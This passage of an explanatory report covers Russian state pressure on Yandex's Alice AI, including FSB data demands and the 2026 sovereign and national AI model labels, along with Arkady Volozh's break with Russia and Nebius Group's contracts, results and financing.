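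Russia's presidential academy, a state institution that trains officials, has since ranked Alice AI first for agreement with "national values", according to Res Publica. Researchers at the academy also helped to build a test of how models handle social and political subjects, described in *SLAVA* (Четвергов, Шарафетдинов and colleagues, 2025).

### Access to users' data

Russian law also requires online services to help the security services. Amendments in 2014 required online services to keep records of users' communications and hand them over on request. The "Yarovaya law" of July 2016 extended this to the content of messages and calls, and the duty to store that content began in 2018.

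Yandex has resisted some of these demands. In September 2022 a court fined it 400,000 roubles for withholding user data from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and in June 2023 it was fined 2 million roubles, then about $24,000. Yandex argued that sanctions kept it from buying the foreign equipment it needed to comply, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines Tech Giant Yandex 2M Rubles* (2023).

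The dispute extended to Alice in 2025. On 10 June a Moscow judge fined Yandex 10,000 roubles ($124) for refusing to give the FSB round-the-clock remote access to data from the company's smart-home system, Meduza's *Always listening* (2025) reported. Yandex sent nobody to the hearing and did not comment publicly, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025). Industry sources suggested that Yandex refused because complying would cost far more than paying the fines.

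The order in the case covered data such as user IDs, registration details and changes to linked phone numbers, according to www1.ru (2025). The case does not show that the FSB can listen through Alice's speakers. A human rights lawyer raised the possibility that the FSB might listen in or control other devices in the home when describing what full access could allow. Yandex's developers say the speakers send the company's servers only commands addressed to Alice, and a 2019 test by Roskomsvoboda, an internet freedom group, supported this.

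Yandex refused to give the FSB permanent direct access, which would let the agency look up users without asking each time, but it still hands over user data in response to most official requests. It did so for 93,647 requests in 2025, or 85% of those it received, up from 57,434 (74%) in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Tech Giant Yandex Handed Over User Data in 85 Percent*.

### Sovereign and national models

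The state can also reward developers. On 8 July 2026 the lower house of parliament passed a law creating two official labels for large AI models, "sovereign" and "national", the legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported. A sovereign model must come from a Russian company that carries out every stage of development and can reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model also needs a Russian developer, but may use foreign components, including openly licensed models. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

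An earlier, stricter draft would have required developers to train these models only on Russian data and to employ only Russian citizens to build them. Rosneft, Wildberries and other large companies objected that such rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time to bring products to market, according to SecurityLab (2026).

The labels take effect on 1 March 2027. The law gives developers access to state data for training, and lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Systems that already use other large models are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia. Izvestia (2026) also reported plans for simpler paperwork and favourable terms for renting data-centre space, although parliament had rejected a proposal to build state data centres for training. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev,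 expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, and wants schools, hospitals, government bodies and critical infrastructure to give them priority, according to Profile (2026).

In June 2026 SecurityLab cited unnamed sources as saying that Sber's model fitted the sovereign label and Yandex's the national one. That is consistent with the origin of Alice AI LLM, which Yandex built on Alibaba's Qwen. The next month Sber's chief executive, German Gref, publicly accused Yandex of basing YandexGPT 5 on Qwen too, which Yandex denied, according to Res Publica. Gref had a commercial interest in the distinction. Since then Yandex has released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it trained from scratch and which seems to fit the sovereign label better. Its use of Chinese methods may not disqualify it, because the definition depends on who develops the model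 and whether they can reproduce it.

The values check matters more for Alice's political answers than the choice of label, because both labels require it. Until now, Yandex has mainly had to worry about being punished for a wrong answer. From March 2027, its models' answers could also determine whether it can sell them to schools and ministries. If the examiners count a refusal as a failure, Yandex will have a commercial reason to make Alice give the official account on questions it now refuses to answer.

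## Arkady Volozh and Nebius Group

Arkady Volozh, who ran Yandex until 2022, is the founder and chief executive of Nebius Group. The company gave up Alice and the language models in the sale and now rents out computing power outside Russia, so Russia's rules for AI models do not apply to it. Volozh was under EU sanctions from June 2022 to March 2024, which would have made it very difficult for him to lead a Dutch company during that time.

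### Volozh's break with Russia

The EU sanctioned Volozh in June 2022 (some reports wrongly say 2023). The BBC's *Yandex founder slams Russia's 'barbaric' war in Ukraine* reports that the EU held him responsible for supporting policies that threatened Ukraine's sovereignty, and cited Yandex's promotion of Kremlin narratives in its search results. He resigned as chief executive the same month. On 30 December he announced that he was leaving Yandex but was interested in advising four international start-ups that could develop outside it, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. Those start-ups became the core of Nebius.

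For almost eighteen months Volozh said nothing in public about the war. In August 2023, journalists noticed that his personal website called him a "Kazakhstan-born, Israeli tech entrepreneur" and left out Russia. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Co-Founder Arkady Volozh Condemns 'Barbaric' War in Ukraine* (2023) describes the backlash. On 10 August he issued a statement, which Mironenko's *Yandex founder Arkady Volozh condemns "barbaric Russian invasion of Ukraine* in The Bell reproduces in full. "Russia's invasion of Ukraine is barbaric, and I am categorically against it," he wrote. He accepted a share of responsibility for Russia's actions and said that in hindsight he would have done some things at Yandex differently.

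Volozh said he had stayed silent because helping engineers leave Russia required discretion, and that they were now out. Within days his lawyers asked the EU to lift the sanctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe, citing the Financial Times, reported that the request raised the question of whether sanctioned Russians who condemn the war should be able to get off the list. Britain had just dropped its sanctions on the banker Oleg Tinkov, who had condemned the war. The EU removed Volozh from its list on 12 March 2024, according to RFE/RL's *EU Removes Yandex Co-Founder Volozh From Sanctions List*. In February 2026 he renounced his Russian citizenship.

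Volozh's critics believed he spoke out against the invasion only when he needed something from the EU. An unnamed Kremlin official also mocked the delay, telling The Moscow Times that Volozh must have had business to settle. The timing is consistent with both that view and Volozh's own explanation. Many of the people who went to the Dutch company had left Russia after the invasion, and a public denunciation could have caused problems for those still trying to leave.

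Some experts thought the EU's reasons were weak. The passages the BBC quotes are specific about what Yandex did but vague about Volozh's own part in it, though as chief executive he was answerable for its conduct. The Kremlin official said Volozh had tried to ignore official wishes about search results but "we always managed to convince him". The official is anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence, but if it is true, Volozh resisted and Yandex complied anyway.

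### Remaining ties to Russia

Public scrutiny of Nebius's origins has focused more on Volozh than on the company. The main official action against the company was Nasdaq's attempt to delist it. Both that attempt and the sanctions on Volozh concerned the period when the group still owned Yandex.

Nebius says it has had no business in Russia since the sale closed in July 2024. The terms of the sale support this, since they gave Nebius no long-term rights to Yandex's software. One legal connection remains, Nebius's promise not to compete with Yandex, but it gives Yandex no say in running Nebius.

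The other connection is the staff. About 1,000 of the people Nebius started with had worked for Yandex. Their experience was the most valuable thing Nebius inherited, and it is also why questions about its origins are likely to continue.

### How Nebius sells computing

Besides those engineers, Nebius began with the Finnish data centre, Avride and TripleTen. It also has stakes in Toloka and in ClickHouse, a database company whose software originated at Yandex. The cloud business has since outgrown the rest of the group, bringing in $974 million of its $981 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026).

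Nebius is one of the companies that investors call neoclouds, which fill data centres with Nvidia GPUs and rent them out. Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI computing, but alongside many other services. Nebius sells AI computing in several forms, which differ in how much work and risk the company takes on.

Nebius's largest customers rent whole clusters of thousands of connected GPUs for years at a time and run their own software on them. This gives Nebius a predictable income, but the company depends on very few buyers and has little to offer them beyond having the chips running on time.

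Smaller companies rent GPUs in a shared cloud, where Nebius supplies the software for storing data, scheduling jobs and replacing failed machines. Nebius can charge for the extra engineering this requires, and losing any one customer matters less.

Nebius also runs open-weight models itself and charges by the token, through a service called Token Factory. Customers of the service don't have to manage GPUs. The company presented it to investors in late 2025, as recorded in BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Nebius earns more if it can get more tokens from each chip, but it bears the cost of idle chips.

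### The big contracts and Nvidia's stake

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy computing worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion from Nebius, most of it from a new site in New Jersey. Meta followed on 11 November with a five-year agreement worth about $3 billion, which Nebius (2025) announced with its quarterly results. Volozh told shareholders that the Meta contract would have been bigger if Nebius had had more capacity to sell, according to TechInformed.

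Meta signed another agreement with Nebius in March 2026, worth up to $27 billion. It committed to buy $12 billion of dedicated GPU capacity and up to $15 billion of further capacity that Nebius can first offer to other customers. Nebius can try to sell this further capacity at a higher price, knowing that Meta will buy what is left.

Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius the same month and disclosed a 9.3% stake in July 2026. The investment shows confidence from a company that knows the market well, but Nvidia is not an independent investor, because it is helping to finance a customer that spends much of its money on Nvidia's chips. The $2 billion also equals only about 7% of Nebius's planned capital spending for 2026.

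Nebius has since signed a growing number of smaller deals. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed four cloud contracts averaging more than $1 billion each, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). The software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake later signed their first multi-year agreements with Nebius.

Nebius still relies heavily on two customers, Microsoft and Meta. At the end of September it had about $38.7 billion of contracted work left to deliver, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). The two companies' firm commitments came to at least $32.4 billion when they signed, and Nebius has so far delivered only a small part of that.

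### The third quarter of 2026

Nebius reported its results on 12 November. Revenue rose to $980.8 million from $146.1 million a year earlier, and the net loss shrank from $119.6 million to $37.5 million. Analysts had expected revenue of about $907.5 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

Phillips (2026) notes in *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* that about $325 million of the quarter's revenue was a one-time item from a new partner arrangement. Without it, revenue would have been about $656 million, four and a half times the figure for a year earlier but only 13% more than the previous quarter's $582 million. The reported rise from the previous quarter was 68%.

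The same item complicates the profit figures. Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million, and its loss came from financing: $112.5 million of interest, and $49.5 million spent on getting holders of convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. But without the one-time revenue, Nebius would have made an operating loss, unless that revenue was expensive to earn. The profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months of the year does not show that the business itself is profitable either, because it includes a gain of $780.6 million on the value of Nebius's stakes in other companies.

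Nebius also said its revenue for 2026 would be at the low end of its forecast of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. Some of the data centres it rents from outside developers are late and will open in the first half of 2027, including the later stages of the New Jersey project. *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report, attributes the delays to missing power connections. Nebius said the customers' contracts remained in force.

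CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had the same problem a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast after a developer fell behind schedule, but the customer accepted later delivery and extended the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. If Nebius's customers also accept delays, its sales will mostly be postponed rather than lost, though it has to keep paying interest while it waits.

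The shares fell by nearly 17% on the day of the results, according to another German report, *Nebius* (2026). By 16 November they had dropped from $154.69 to $107.13, or 31% in three sessions, and stood 63% below their June peak of $286.69. Part of the fall reflected a general decline in AI stocks, and Phillips links the selling to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before. But Nebius fell much further than a bad week for the industry could explain, and analysts worried most about its spending. The shares were still worth more than seven times their price when trading resumed in October 2024, which was $14.44.

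### Paying for the data centres

Nebius expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026, mainly on chips and data centres. That is about nine times its revenue of roughly $3 billion. By the end of September it had spent $15.4 billion, leaving $11.6 billion for the last three months of the year, and had $7.4 billion in cash.

Customers fund a growing share of Nebius's capital spending. The company expects them to pay about $10 billion in advance in 2026, or 37% of that year's capital spending. The rest has to come from lenders, shareholders and Nebius's own cash. In November 2025 the company announced an "at-the-market" programme, which lets it sell new shares gradually on the exchange.

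For 2027 Nebius forecasts capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion and revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion. Volozh told shareholders that prepayments and borrowing secured on contracts should cover 75% to 85% of the spending. In this kind of borrowing, the lender's security is the money that a creditworthy customer has promised to pay, so Nebius can borrow more cheaply than it could on its own name. His figures imply the following:

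| 2027 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $40–45 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Covered by prepayments and secured borrowing | $30–38 billion | $34 billion |
| Prepayments | $17–20 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Secured borrowing | $10–21 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Still to find | $6–11 billion | $8.5 billion |

The midpoint for secured borrowing is more than the $14 billion of long-term debt that Nebius had at the end of September. Sources differ on what the 75% to 85% includes. 金融界's account of the shareholder letter lists prepayments and secured borrowing, but ServerNews adds the company's own cash. If ServerNews is right, Nebius would need to borrow less against its contracts, but it could not use the same cash to close the remaining gap.

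Selling shares is one way to close the gap, but the fall in the share price has made that much more expensive. Raising $8.5 billion would have taken about 30 million new shares at the June peak, compared with 79 million at $107.13.

### Whether the model can work

The best argument for Nebius is that its customers are taking on more of the risk. In the second quarter, prepayments on the big new contracts covered 50% to 60% of the cost of the capacity the customers were buying. In the third, they covered more than 100% on new contracts that met certain criteria. A company that receives the full cost of its chips before installing them faces little risk from its lenders. It can also tolerate some delay and does not have to guess whether demand will appear.

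Prices have also risen. Customer contracts signed in the third quarter bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, up from $20–25 million in the second. At that price, about 500 megawatts running all year would produce the revenue forecast for 2027. Nebius has contracted for eight times as much power, 4 gigawatts, although securing power is only an early step towards a working data centre. The company estimates that new capacity now earns back its cost in 19 months, down from 22, on customer contracts of one to three years.

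That estimate is based on revenue, so it presumably leaves out electricity, staff and interest. If revenue takes 19 months to cover the cost, a one-year contract brings in less than two thirds of it, and Nebius must then find another customer for chips that are no longer new. A three-year contract brings in almost twice the cost.

Prepayments also reduce the cash Nebius receives later. When it delivers computing that a customer has prepaid for, it records revenue but receives no new cash, and it still has to pay for power and interest. This is hard to see while Nebius is growing rapidly, because each year's new prepayments are larger than the last. If new orders slowed, Nebius would be serving customers who had already paid much of their bill, while its debts still fell due.

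Customers agree to such terms because GPUs are scarce. They would have less reason to pay in advance if the big cloud companies caught up with demand, or if AI developers needed less computing than they expect. Nebius's largest customers, Microsoft and Meta, are building their own data centres and could eventually do without it.

Nebius's profits also depend on how long its chips stay useful. The company expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027, assuming its computing equipment lasts five years. Over that period, $10 billion of equipment adds $2 billion a year to its costs. If newer chips made the equipment obsolete after four years, the annual cost would be $2.5 billion, and Nebius would break even later.

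Investors disagree about how to weigh all this. After the results, the broker D.A. Davidson halved its target for the share price to $125, while Citi cut its own only to $215, twice the market price. Phillips reports that Barron's found analysts worried about the spending rather than demand. That seems right for 2027, since customers have already committed to much of the capacity. The years after the first contracts end are more uncertain, because Nebius will have to rent out tens of billions of dollars' worth of ageing chips again at the market price at the time.
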